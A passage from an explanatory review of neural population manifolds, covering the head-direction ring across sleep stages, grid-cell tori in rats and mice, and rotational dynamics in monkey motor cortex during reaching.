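Knowing that the shape was a ring, the team fitted a closed curve to it, made of twelve points joined by straight segments. An algorithm moved the points until the curve ran close to the data without becoming needlessly long. They used distance along the curve as the angle, scaled so that one lap equals 360°. To decode any moment, they found the point on the curve nearest to the population activity vector and read off its angle. They named the method SPUD, for spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding. They needed camera tracking of the mouse's head only afterwards, to decide which point of the ring to call 0° and which direction to count in, because neural activity alone cannot determine either.

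The decoded angle closely matched the measured head direction. In the three mice with the best decoding, the root-mean-square error was below 0.5 radians (29°), and the team used these mice for their analyses of dynamics. Tuning curves made by averaging each neuron's firing at each decoded angle captured 71% of the variance of the curves computed in the usual way from the camera data.

This agreement also supports one of the theory's six predictions, that directions are evenly spaced around the ring. The method assigns equal angles to equal lengths of the curve, so it would have decoded badly if some directions took up more of the ring than others.

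The team then checked whether these cells might encode anything else. In one recording, the decoded angle accounted for 94% of the covariation between neurons, while the measured head direction accounted for 75%. This comparison somewhat favours the decoded angle because the team computed it from the spikes of the same neurons. But simulated neurons with only tuning to this angle and independent noise produced a cloud as thick as the real one. If the cells carry another signal while the mice are awake, it is smaller than the noise in these recordings.

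The thalamic activity traced a shape with an intrinsic dimension of one. The task cannot explain why the shape is so simple, because at least five quantities vary as a mouse forages: its two position coordinates, its direction, its speed and its turning speed.

### The same ring in REM sleep

A circuit that only relayed sensory signals would also produce this ring in a waking mouse. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) fitted a different model to the same recordings, one whose dynamics could change with the measured heading. It also found a ring, but at each heading the modelled activity settled to a single fixed point, as it would if sensory signals held it there. Waking data alone therefore provide little evidence about whether the circuit holds its own state.

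Rapid eye movement (REM) sleep is a better test because the brain is then about as active as when awake but receives almost no sensory input. The 2019 team found the ring again in REM sleep, and it coincided with the waking ring when they plotted the two together. The decoded heading wandered around the ring while the mouse lay still.

The average change in the decoded angle did not depend on the angle, and over ten sessions the population spent about equal time at every heading. The heading therefore did not move quickly towards a few favoured positions and stay there.

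To test whether the state returned to the ring, the team divided the space into small boxes and averaged the state's movements within each box. Movements in opposite directions cancelled on the ring, while the averages off the ring were larger and pointed mostly back towards it. There was also some net movement parallel to the ring, so the states did not always return by the shortest path.

This evidence is weaker than that from the fly, where a laser drove the activity out of its normal pattern. The mouse analysis relies on the population's spontaneous departures from the ring, and measurement noise would produce some of the same return flow. A chance burst of spikes can make a state appear far from the ring, and the next estimate will probably lie closer, whatever the circuit does. The team's control, which randomly reassigned the movements to positions, does not remove this effect.

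### What limits the memory

When the mice were awake, the squared change in heading at first grew with the square of the elapsed time, because a head that is turning usually keeps turning. In REM sleep it grew in direct proportion to time, as in a random walk. The rate was 1.1 square radians per second in one mouse, and 0.52 and 1.3 in the other two. At 1.1, the heading typically moves about 60° in a second.

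The team compared this with an attractor network whose neurons each had their own independent noise. Such noise barely moves the bump, so the model's rate was 20 to 50 times too low, enough for the heading to wander by roughly 10° in a second. The model matched the data once the team added modest noise to its velocity input, about as strong as the input that a waking mouse's head turns produce.

The researchers concluded from the mouse data that noise in the input, rather than noise within the circuit, limits how well the compass holds a heading. Fly data are consistent with this, since most of the fly compass's error seems to build up during turns. However, the mouse result rests on a comparison with only one model, and nobody recorded the noisy input directly.

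The six predictions for an integrating attractor are therefore supported by different kinds of evidence. The recordings directly test the shape of the ring, its even spacing and the absence of favoured positions. Recordings during REM sleep directly test whether the brain can maintain the states without sensory input, but not whether the thalamus can do so on its own, because the thalamus might copy a ring from another region. The evidence that stray states return to the ring comes from observation without intervention. The claim that a velocity signal pushes the state along the ring is inferred from how fast the heading wanders.

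### A cone in non-REM sleep

In non-REM sleep, populations in the thalamus and cortex alternate between activity and near silence. The barcode no longer had the long bar that indicates a loop, and the states filled a cone. The cone's rim overlapped the waking ring, and its tip was close to the state in which no neurons fire. The angle around the cone still represented head direction, and the distance from the tip measured the total firing rate, which rose and fell.

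When the team reduced the input to all neurons in their attractor model by varying amounts, it produced the same cone without any change to its connections. They infer that some other mechanism keeps the total drive constant in waking and REM sleep but lapses in non-REM sleep. The ring therefore strictly fails the persistence test in non-REM sleep because its shape changes, although the order of the cells around it stays the same.

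The heading also moved differently, sometimes jittering within a small region and sometimes sweeping steadily in one direction at about eight times its waking speed. The sweeps coincided with stronger electrical activity at around 12 Hz, the frequency of brief events called sleep spindles. Earlier decoders, trained on waking data, had missed the sweeps because they forced every state onto the waking ring. The model reproduced the sweeps only when its velocity input had fluctuations lasting about 200 milliseconds.

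Viejo and Peyrache (2020), in *Precise coupling of the thalamic head-direction system to hippocampal ripples*, recorded the thalamus and hippocampus together and found that thalamic activity returns to the rim around sharp wave-ripples, brief hippocampal events that accompany the replay of past routes. In seven sessions from three mice, the thalamic state was furthest from the centre, and the heading steadiest, about 17 milliseconds before the peak of a ripple. The heading varied almost randomly from one ripple to the next.

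### Other methods and other recordings

In 2019, two groups found the same ring with other methods. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn used persistent cohomology, which assigns an angle to each point directly from the loop it detects. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues, in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, applied a different dimensionality-reduction algorithm to recordings from the 2015 experiments. They found one connected piece with one hole and no cavity in both waking and REM sleep. They then worked out each neuron's tuning from REM sleep alone and used it to decode the awake mouse's heading, up to the choice of zero point and direction of rotation. They could also decode one mouse's heading with the mapping from another mouse.

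Rubin and colleagues used largely the same animals as the 2019 team, so their result supports the analysis more than it adds new evidence about the brain. Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024), in *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, made new recordings in the postsubiculum of 32 mice. Using Isomap, they found that the activity of head-direction cells formed a ring with the same radius in waking and REM sleep. They did not analyse non-REM sleep.

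They were mainly interested in 427 fast-spiking cells, which inhibit their neighbours. Many of these cells have two or three preferred directions, evenly spaced around the circle, and their tuning looks irregular beside the single peak of a head-direction cell. But the tuning curves the group computed from the angle on the ring in REM sleep resembled those from waking, so the inhibitory cells follow the ring even with almost no sensory input.

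To find out where this tuning comes from, the group used light to raise the firing of the thalamic head-direction cells. The tuning curves of the postsubiculum's head-direction cells scaled up proportionally, so these cells fired more mainly in their preferred directions. The inhibitory cells' firing rose by the same amount in every direction, which means that the thalamus sends them a signal without directional content. Simulations reproduced the inhibitory cells' odd tuning curves by giving them random connections from local head-direction cells, with a few connections much stronger than the rest. Inhibition in this part of the mouse brain could arise from nearly random wiring, whereas in the fly it follows an orderly layout around the ring.

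The ring is also stable over long periods. Sofia Skromne Carrasco, Guillaume Viejo and Adrien Peyrache followed the same postsubiculum cells for months, as Neuroscience News reported in *The Brain's Compass Keeps Memories Stable*. According to the DANDI archive's list of *Public Dandisets*, some mice spent a month in a single environment, and others spent two months in environments that changed every two weeks. The relations between cells stayed much the same throughout. Each environment also had its own alignment between the compass and the landmarks, which lasted for weeks even after a single visit. However, small changes in how coherently the cells fired indicated which environment the mouse was in.

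### When the landmarks move

The one-dimensional description holds best in stable surroundings. Ajabi and colleagues tested it by interfering with a landmark, a single white stripe on a circular screen around the small platform that their mice explored. Only three of the twelve mice yielded enough cells. With the stripe in place, the group could decode heading with a median error of 6°, and a plot of the activity formed a ring. The plot used the measured heading as the angle, and a neural network set the radius to capture the variation that heading did not explain.

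The researchers switched the stripe off for two minutes and then brought it back 90° away. The heading rotated through all the angles in between to match the new position, and the population stayed in single-bump states throughout. The total firing rate, which the researchers call network gain, fell during these corrections, and fell most in the fastest ones. The gain corresponds to the radius in the plot, so it forms a second dimension of the activity.

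In darkness the gain fell again, but least when the heading pointed to where the stripe had been. The positions on the ring were therefore not all equal in a waking mouse that remembered a landmark, although they had seemed equal in REM sleep. Memory of the surroundings also affected the heading. When the screen went dark after the shifted stripe had been visible for two minutes, the heading tended to drift back towards its original alignment. This drift was much stronger after only 20 seconds of exposure.

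In its last experiment, the group rotated the stripe at 1.5° or 3° per second for seven minutes, and the heading followed it. When they switched the stripe off, the heading kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed. A compass driven only by visible landmarks would have stopped turning. In the group's model, the visual motion recalibrates the signal from the balance organs, which then keeps pushing the bump after the stripe is gone. The continued rotation supports a velocity input more directly than the wandering in sleep does, though the recalibration is still a hypothesis.

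### Which region holds the ring

Much of the head-direction signal originates below the thalamus, particularly in the lateral mammillary nucleus, which passes it to the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus. To test whether the thalamus just copies a ring from there, Viejo and Peyrache recorded both regions in waking and sleep and presented the results at a conference as *Thalamic head-direction cells are organized irrespective of their inputs* (2022). In REM sleep, the mammillary cells were as well coordinated as in waking. In non-REM sleep, they often fired together regardless of their preferred directions, while the thalamic cells recorded at the same time kept their usual coordination.

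A 2025 preprint, *Coherent dynamics of thalamic head-direction neurons irrespective of input*, followed this up by manipulating activity along the pathway as well as recording it. The thalamic cells stayed coherent when their upstream inputs lost their correlations, especially in non-REM sleep. The preprint concludes that thalamic circuits are sufficient to generate and maintain the pattern, which makes it unlikely that they simply copy their input. This goes further than the 2019 analysis, which could not determine whether the dynamics were local to the thalamus or depended on longer loops through the brain.

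The ring does not seem to need visual experience. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, decoded the activity of thalamic cells in rat pups whose eyes had not yet opened. The pups' directional signal was unstable, which the researchers traced to a weak signal for turning speed that moved the internal heading by less than the head had turned. Such a fault would affect how the bump moves, not whether it exists.

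None of these recordings shows how the cells are connected, so the wiring the models predict has yet to be tested in the mouse. The classical models also predict that all cells have the same tuning curve, shifted to different preferred directions, but the shape of the curve varies between mouse cells. Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits*, describe a conflict between the symmetry the models require and its apparent absence in mammalian recordings. They study how neurons that look disorderly individually can still produce orderly activity together.

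## Grid cells and the torus

Grid cells fit the classical requirement of identical, shifted tuning curves better than the mouse's head-direction cells do. As a rat explores, a grid cell fires at many places on the floor, called firing fields, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The pattern is also called hexagonal because each field has six nearest neighbours. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described it in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Grid cells belong to modules. Within a module, all the lattices have about the same spacing and orientation, but each is shifted by a different amount, called the cell's phase.

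### How a lattice becomes a torus

In a module whose fields are 60 cm apart, four neighbouring fields of one cell form the corners of a rhombus with 60 cm sides and angles of 60° and 120°. The rhombus covers 0.31 square metres, so a box 1.5 metres on each side holds about seven copies.

If the rat starts on the left side of the rhombus and runs 60 cm parallel to the base, it reaches the matching point on the right side. Every cell in the module fires there as it did at the start, because every lattice repeats after the same 60 cm. The population activity vector is therefore the same at both points, so the left and right sides of the rhombus represent the same states. Gluing them together gives a tube. The top and bottom sides also match, so the ends of the tube join to make a torus. Because the rhombus leans, its top is displaced by half a side relative to its bottom, and one end of the tube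 must be rotated half a turn before the ends are joined. Mathematicians call the result a twisted torus, which has the same topology as an ordinary torus.

A formula makes the dimensions explicit. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses a standard idealisation in which a grid cell's firing rate is a sum of three plane waves:

r(x) = A + B [cos k₁·(x − c) + cos k₂·(x − c) + cos k₃·(x − c)].

Here x is the rat's position, c is the centre of one of the cell's fields, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are vectors of equal length that point 120° apart. Like a harmonic in the eight-neuron ring, each wave contributes two fixed patterns across the cells, so the module's activity occupies six dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is two, because the three vectors add up to zero, so the phases of two waves determine the phase of the third.

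As with the ring, unconnected cells with the same hexagonal fields would trace a torus while the rat explores. Finding a torus in a waking rat therefore confirms the predicted shape, but it doesn't show what makes the fields hexagonal or keeps the cells' activity coordinated.

### A network that forms the lattice itself

Attractor theory has an answer, which Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, worked out in simulations. They arranged model neurons on a flat sheet and gave each one the equation

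τ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + f(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ + Bᵢ),

where sᵢ is the activity of neuron i, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, Bᵢ is outside input, and f sets negative values to zero. The time constant τ is 10 milliseconds. Each neuron inhibits a ring of neurons around it, and the whole sheet receives steady excitation.

If the inhibition is strong enough, uniform activity becomes unstable, much as it does in the head-direction model. Active neurons silence the neurons around them, so activity persists only in separate blobs, which settle into a triangular lattice. The whole pattern can shift in any direction without changing its energy. Shifting each blob to its neighbor's position reproduces the same pattern, so the distinct stable states are the shifts within one rhombus, and they form a torus.

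To make the pattern follow the rat, Burak and Fiete gave each neuron a preferred direction of movement. The neuron receives extra input when the rat moves that way, and its outgoing connections are shifted by a few neurons in the corresponding direction on the sheet. When the rat is still, neurons with opposite preferences balance each other. When the rat runs north, the north-preferring neurons become more active than the others and move the pattern along the sheet. An electrode at a fixed spot in the sheet would record firing each time a blob passed, at equal distances along the rat's path, which is how a grid cell fires.

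In one version of the network, Burak and Fiete connected neurons at each edge of the sheet to those at the opposite edge, which gave the wiring the topology of a torus. With about 16,000 neurons and no noise, this version tracked a real rat's position over 260 metres and 20 minutes with an error below 15 cm. The grid spacing was about 48 cm. A sheet with unconnected edges could be as accurate, but only after careful tuning. When the input fell slightly more sharply near the edges, the pattern rotated, and it stuck in place at rat speeds below about 10 cm per second.

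Random spiking makes the stored position drift, but the drift is slower in larger networks. With 10,000 Poisson-spiking neurons, it would blur the grid after about 400 seconds without landmarks. Like the circle for head direction, the sheet is a diagram of the neurons' connections, not their positions in the brain, where neighbouring grid cells have different phases.

### Recording whole modules

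Testing for the torus took many more cells than testing for the ring, because the cells have to cover a surface instead of a line. Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with many recording sites, made this possible. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) used them in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* to record 7,671 units (sets of spikes that each appear to come from one neuron) in three rats.

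They grouped cells whose firing maps repeated in a similar way, without assuming a hexagonal pattern, and found six modules. Three came from rat R, two from rat Q and one from rat S. They set aside cells that also responded strongly to head direction, which left 65 to 149 "pure" grid cells per module in the first analysis.

They treated each module separately. They smoothed the spike trains over about 50 milliseconds, dropped moments when the rat was nearly still, and kept the 15,000 population activity vectors with the highest average firing. They then reduced each vector to six numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The rat's position explained much less of the activity beyond the sixth component, which matches the six dimensions of the plane-wave formula. Finally, they thinned the cloud to 1,200 points from its densest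 regions and computed the barcode.

A torus should have four long bars, one for the single connected piece, two for the loops and one for the cavity. All six modules had them while the rats foraged in an open box. To see whether chance could produce such bars, the group shifted each cell's spikes in time by a separate random amount, which preserves each cell's firing pattern but destroys the timing between cells. They ran the same analysis on 1,000 shuffled versions, and in every module the four bars were longer than any from the shuffled data. The researchers call this test a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

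A barcode alone cannot identify a torus, because a sphere with two separate loops attached has the same Betti numbers. The group therefore used persistent cohomology to assign two angles to every population activity vector, one for each loop in the data, and plotted them against the rat's position. The angles advanced in stripes across the box, along directions 60° apart, as expected for a rhombus with its opposite sides joined. Almost every cell fired at a single patch of this torus, although it fired at many places in the box. A three-dimensional picture made with the program UMAP also looked like a doughnut, but the group relied on the barcode because such pictures are hard to measure.

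In five of the six modules, position on the torus also predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's tracked position did. To keep the comparison fair, the group left out the cell being predicted when decoding the torus and took the torus coordinates from a different environment. They also added noise to those coordinates to allow for errors in tracking the rat.

Some of the mismatch between the torus and the floor may be meaningful. According to Norwegian SciTech News (2025), researchers at the same institute found that as a rat runs, its grid activity repeatedly sweeps away from its true position. Each sweep starts where the rat is, moves forward and to one side, and dies out. The next sweep goes to the other side.

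### The same torus on a track and in sleep

Walls, corners and rewards can distort the grid pattern on the floor. Gardner and colleagues used this effect by having the rats run on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel with four spokes. The cells' firing fields were no longer strictly regular, but the population's activity still lay on a torus.

The group then compared where on the torus each cell fired in the open box and on the track, counting a full lap around either loop as 360°. On average, a cell's firing centre moved by 31.5° between the two environments, which corresponds to about 5 cm on the floor in a module with 60 cm spacing. When the researchers randomly matched cells in one environment with cells in the other, the average distance was 135.8°, close to the 138° expected for two random points. Part of the 31.5° shift came from fitting the torus separately in each environment.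 With the same coordinates for both, the average shift was 16°.

Burak and Fiete had predicted this result. In their model, the firing pattern on the floor stretches if the population pattern moves more slowly in one direction at the same running speed, but the relations between cells stay fixed. Gardner and colleagues likewise conclude that the distortions arise in the mapping from the floor to the torus, not in the torus. A 2025 study, *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation*, found the same separation as animals learned a new environment. Individual fields shifted and the map broke into fragments, but pairs of cells from the same module kept their correlations.

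The group also looked for the torus during REM sleep and slow-wave sleep, the deep part of non-REM sleep. The rats slept in a dark-walled box, so they were not moving across a floor.

| Module | Pure grid cells in the sleep analysis | Open box | REM sleep | Slow-wave sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 111 | torus | torus | only in one class of cells |
| R2 | 152 | torus | torus | torus |
| R3 | 165 | torus | torus | torus |
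| Q1 | 94 | torus | torus | torus |
| Q2 | 65 | torus | torus | torus |
| S1 | 72 | torus | none | none |

Activity in five of the six modules formed a torus during REM sleep, and in four during slow-wave sleep. In those modules, the cells also kept roughly the same positions on the torus. Their centres moved by about 31.5° between the open box and REM sleep and 29.8° between the open box and slow-wave sleep, compared with 135.8° for shuffled cells.

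The slow-wave result applies only to the active parts of slow-wave sleep. The analysis kept the 15,000 most active vectors, which discards the moments of near silence. In the head-direction system, those moments formed the tip of the cone. If a grid-cell module's activity also shrinks towards silence between bursts, this analysis would miss it.

### Why two modules failed

The failures in R1 and S1 could mean that the torus disappears in some modules during sleep, or that the analysis missed it. To find out, Gardner and colleagues sorted the grid cells by spike timing. Bursty cells fire in rapid clusters. Theta-modulated cells follow the theta rhythm, an oscillation of about 8 cycles per second that accompanies running. The remaining cells do neither strongly.

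Modules R1 and S1 had the most theta-modulated cells. Theta-modulated cells included 80% of the cells tuned to both position and head direction, but only 11% of the pure grid cells. During slow-wave sleep, the correlations between theta-modulated cells in these two modules depended more on head direction than on position on the torus. Their activity therefore adds a dimension to the point cloud, which can hide the torus.

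When the group analysed only the 69 bursty cells of R1, the four bars of a torus appeared in slow-wave sleep. They then used the coordinates from this torus to check the other cells, and found that all three classes had kept their positions. The torus was therefore present in the full module, but the earlier analysis had not detected it.

The explanation for S1 is less certain. The researchers suggest that its 72 cells may have been too few, but Q2 showed a torus in both sleep stages with only 65 cells. The mixture of cell types may matter more, or S1 may have had a weaker torus from the start.

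### A torus on a running wheel

If the network itself produces the torus, the torus should also appear when an animal moves in only one dimension. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn tested this with existing recordings from head-fixed mice running on a wheel. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) groups the cells by the correlations between their spike trains, without using position.

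In one mouse, the activity of a group of 211 cells had the barcode of a torus both on the wheel and in an open box, and the cells fired at the same places on the torus in both. On the wheel, the state moved mostly in one direction. A straight path at an odd angle to the lattice wraps around the torus repeatedly, each time along a slightly different line, so running in one dimension can cover much of a two-dimensional surface.

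Hermansen and colleagues then analyzed recordings from mice running through a virtual corridor. They found 20 groups of cells whose activity had the toroidal structure of a grid module. In the recordings they could compare, the cells kept their positions on the torus through normal trials, darkness, and changes in the scenery. The alignment between the torus and the corridor was much less stable and sometimes drifted even when nothing in the corridor had changed. When the experimenters reduced the contrast of the visual cues, the alignment quickly disappeared, and it returned to its earlier form when they restored the contrast.

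In other trials, the experimenters halved the speed at which the scenery moved relative to the wheel, so a mouse had to run twice as far to cross the same corridor. The path of the cells' activity on the torus would have stayed the same length if it depended only on the scenery, and doubled if it depended only on running. The path became longer in 14 of 15 groups of cells, so the mouse's own movement helped drive the activity, although visual cues also affected it.

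In 75 cells with head-direction tuning from Gardner and colleagues' rat R, the same method produced a barcode with three loops. Two matched the directions of the grid and the third matched head direction. The method also recovered a ring from one mouse's head-direction cells in slow-wave sleep, where earlier analyses had failed. Because the method favours the densest regions of the cloud, this ring does not rule out the cone.

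Running speed changes the manifold too. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* (2025) fitted a surface to grid cell activity with two coordinates for location and one for speed. At any one speed the surface looked like a torus, and it was larger at higher speeds. This resembles the change in the size of the mouse's head-direction ring. The torus therefore describes well how the module represents position, but it doesn't describe all of the module's activity.

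### The feedforward explanation

A hexagonal pattern can also form without an attractor network. Emilio Kropff and Alessandro Treves proposed in 2008 that a grid cell could learn its fields from inputs that already carry spatial information, such as signals from place cells. The cell fires less after it has been active for a while, which spaces out its fields, and as active inputs strengthen, the fields gradually settle into a lattice. In this feedforward explanation, the pattern comes from the inputs to each cell, not from connections among the grid cells. Like the unconnected cells above, cells that formed their fields this way would also produce a torus in a foraging rat.

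Recordings from sleep and from different environments can show whether the grid pattern comes from place cells or from connections within the grid-cell network. Correlations between place cells in the hippocampus change when an animal enters a different environment and when it sleeps. If place cells supplied the grid pattern, the correlations between grid cells should change too. Gardner and colleagues found that they did not, and concluded that connections within the network keep the activity on the torus. They did not rule out that feedforward mechanisms also operate.

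This evidence counts strongly against place cells as the source of the torus, but the torus could still be relayed from another region. Researchers addressed the possibility of a relay for head direction by recording upstream.

*The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the evidence from waking rats. It reanalyses Gardner and colleagues' open-box recordings with a score that runs from 0, for no torus, to 1, for an ideal one. The score measures how closely a barcode resembles a version of itself with only the number of long bars expected for a torus. All the modules had passed the shuffle test, but their scores differed. For the pure cells, S1 scored 0.60 for its loops and 0.34 for its cavity, while most others scored above 0.7 on both. S1's torus was already poor while the rat was awake, which makes its failure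 in sleep less surprising.

They then shifted the time of every spike by a small random amount. When the shifts exceeded a critical size, which ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds across modules, the torus broke down, but the cells' maps of the floor barely changed. For a module with fields 85 cm apart, the critical size was 294 milliseconds, in which time a rat covers about 5 cm. This blurs the rat's position too little to explain the loss, so the torus in the barcode must depend on the relative timing of spikes from different cells.

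The critical times are similar to the periods of two rhythms in the cells' firing, theta at about 8 cycles per second and eta at about 4. To test whether rhythms could matter, di Sarra and colleagues simulated 75 unconnected cells with hexagonal fields, which fired randomly at rates set by the rat's position. When a shared oscillation also modulated the rates, the barcodes resembled the real ones. Without it, the scores were much lower and varied more between runs. They argue that the oscillation concentrates high activity at its peaks, where the firing patterns are more regular, and that the standard analysis keeps those moments. When they chose moments at random instead, the torus signal in the real data became much weaker.

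The study concludes that its results fit feedforward models better than attractor networks that integrate movement. Its simulation shows that a torus can arise in a foraging rat without connections between grid cells. But the simulated cells stay in step because they all receive the rat's true position, which a sleeping rat's brain does not get from its surroundings. The study covers only the open box and does not explain why the cells keep the same places on the torus in sleep. It also suggests that the circular rim of the wagon wheel could add loops to the barcode, but that would not explain why each cell fired at nearly the same place on the torus as it had in the box.

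Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024) combine the two explanations in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*. They argue that a two-dimensional attractor is complicated to build and too rigid to allow the distortions seen in experiments. In their model, feedforward inputs create the hexagonal fields, and a simpler one-dimensional attractor is enough to align the cells with one another. The population activity still forms a torus, so a torus in the activity does not by itself show that the connections form one.

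### Tori before exploration

If each grid cell learns its pattern from spatial inputs, the pattern should appear only after the animal has explored. Gardner and colleagues had suggested that feedforward inputs might dominate early in development, before the connections between grid cells mature, but recordings from rat pups suggest otherwise.

Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, found tori in the activity of the medial entorhinal cortex in ten-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears are still closed and who cannot yet walk on four legs. According to a seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the pups were asleep and the recordings captured up to about 1,000 units at once. Rings for head direction were already present on day 9. The tori already belonged to separate modules, and they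 appeared as the cells' activity became less synchronised and inhibitory connections increased.

The pups began to explore on about day 15. Over the following days the tori gradually aligned with landmarks, and by three weeks of age the cells had stable, regular firing fields. The torus appeared before these fields, which is the reverse of the order that Kropff and Treves's learning process would produce.

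### What a direct push would add

Grid cells pass the shape test and the persistence test, the latter better than any other system in the mammalian brain. The evidence on the remaining tests is indirect. Gardner and colleagues left open whether the connections have a regular geometric layout or develop from random ones through learning. None of the experiments above pushed the cells' activity off the torus to see whether it would return. Halving the scenery in the virtual corridor came closest to pushing the activity along the torus, but it acted through the mouse's senses and movements rather than directly on the cells.

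In 2009, Burak and Fiete described experiments to test whether grid cells form an attractor network, all for conditions without landmarks or other spatial cues. Stimulating some of the head-direction cells that feed such a network should shift the phase of every grid cell by the same amount, including grid cells that receive no direct input from the stimulated cells. If each grid cell computes its own pattern instead, only those that receive the input should shift. In an attractor network, a random disturbance of many grid cells should fade and leave their phases and the relations between them unchanged. Blocking spikes within the entorhinal cortex while sparing its inputs should remove the periodic signal from the cells' voltage, because in the model that signal comes only from the network.

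The 2026 review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* distinguishes pushes along the manifold, which shift the phase but preserve the structure of the population's activity, from pushes off it, which change the pattern's shape or strength. In the fly, a laser aimed at one part of the ring moved the bump to a chosen heading. This would not work for grid cells, because neighbours in the tissue have different phases, so a spot of light would excite cells from all over the torus. An experimenter would have to identify the cells that share a phase and stimulate them individually.

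## Motor cortex during reaching

Researchers could predict a ring for head-direction cells and a torus for grid cells before they looked at the population. They can't make such a prediction for the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles through the spinal cord. When a monkey reaches for a target, the position and speed of its hand, the forces at its joints and the activity of its muscles all change together. Decades of recordings have not settled which of these the neurons represent.

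In motor cortex, what researchers call the neural manifold is usually a flat subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a plane, that contains most of the variance in the activity. Its intrinsic and embedding dimensions are equal, and the studies below estimate them at six to twelve. A flat subspace has no loops or cavities, so a barcode would provide no information about it. During a reach, the activity follows a path through the subspace, called a trajectory, within a few hundred milliseconds, rather than settling at one point as the compass bump does when an animal is still. Most of the research concerns the shape of this trajectory and what drives it.

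### From tuning to dynamics

The classical account treats motor cortex much like visual cortex. The firing rate of neuron n is a function of quantities such as the hand's velocity or the target's position:

rₙ(t) = fₙ(velocity(t), target position(t), …).

Some neurons fire most for reaches in one direction. But many have firing rates that rise and fall several times during a single reach, or prefer one direction early in the movement and the opposite direction later. The direction a neuron prefers while the monkey prepares to move hardly predicts the direction it prefers during the movement.

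The alternative is to treat the whole population as a dynamical system:

dr/dt = f(r(t)) + u(t).

Here r is the population activity vector and u is input from elsewhere. Apart from the input, the present state determines where the activity goes next. Similarly, a pendulum's position and velocity together determine its next movement, and a plot of one against the other is a loop. On this view, a neuron's tuning to movement is a side effect of the dynamics. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review, describes the field's shift from single-neuron tuning to population-level factors.

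If the state of motor cortex determines its own future, two trajectories of its activity should not pass through the same point in different directions. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence consistent with this from monkeys that cycled with an arm. Activity in motor cortex followed ellipses stacked by cycling speed, and these trajectories tangled much less than those of muscle activity.

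### Fitting a rotation

The best-known test of the dynamical account comes from Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*. Four monkeys reached for targets on a screen, two of them along straight paths only and two along curved paths as well. The target appeared, the monkey waited, and then a cue told it to move. The nine data sets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach each. The researchers averaged each neuron's firing rate over many repetitions of the same reach and processed the averages in four steps:

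1. They scaled the rates so that the most active neurons did not dominate.
2. At each moment, they subtracted each neuron's average over all the reaches, which left only the differences between reaches.
3. They used principal component analysis to reduce the activity to six dimensions.
4. They took 200 milliseconds of activity from the start of the movement-related response and fitted the linear rule dx/dt = Mx, where x is the six-dimensional state and M is a 6 × 6 matrix.

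An unrestricted M has 36 free entries and can describe growth, decay, rotation or any mixture of them. The researchers then fitted a skew-symmetric M, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. This leaves 15 free entries and allows only rotations. In two dimensions, the restricted rule is

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁.

The squared distance from the centre, x₁² + x₂², changes at the rate −2ωx₁x₂ + 2ωx₁x₂, which is zero, so the state stays on a circle and moves around it at ω radians per second. The matrix sets the speed and direction for every reach, and the starting state sets the circle's radius and where on it the motion begins. In six dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix describes up to three rotations in perpendicular planes. The researchers called the method jPCA and plotted the data in the plane with the fastest rotation.

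In that plane, the activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions and reaches that curved clockwise or anticlockwise. The rotation lasted only about 1 to 1.5 cycles, at up to about 2.5 cycles per second. The plane captured 28% of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). Most data sets had two or three rotating planes, which together captured 50–70% of the variance. The rotation-only matrix fitted the data nearly as well as the best unrestricted matrix.

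This simple pattern can explain the confusing behaviour of single neurons. Suppose a neuron's rate follows the first coordinate of a rotating plane:

x₁(t) = x₁(0) cos ωt − x₂(0) sin ωt.

At 12 radians per second, a quarter turn takes 131 milliseconds. The rate then depends only on x₂(0), so the neuron's preference among the reaches may be unrelated to its preference during preparation. After another quarter turn, the rate is −x₁(0), and the neuron prefers the reaches for which it was least active at the start.

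The researchers compared the data with two simulated populations of neurons, one tuned to the hand's velocity and the other to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population rotated consistently, and neither did recorded muscle activity, although muscles also switch on and off several times during a reach. A rotation requires two patterns that stay about a quarter of a cycle apart in all the reaches, and the muscle activity contained no such pair.

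Muscle activity could still be built from rotations. Churchland and colleagues reproduced the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, by adding one coordinate from each of two simulated rotations. In one data set, the rotations ran at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second. The frequencies stayed the same for every reach, and the correlation with the real muscle activity was between 0.97 and 0.99. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curves are smooth and the model had five adjustable parameters for each reach (two amplitudes, two phases and an offset).

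A better test of the model is a prediction that few other theories share. If the rotations have a fixed frequency, they should be no faster during fast reaches than during slow ones. Two monkeys had learned to reach quickly or slowly depending on the colour of the target. The rotations were larger during fast reaches, but not faster. The fitted speeds for fast and slow reaches were 8.8 and 9.8 radians per second in one monkey, and 12.2 and 13.5 in the other.

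### Preparing without moving

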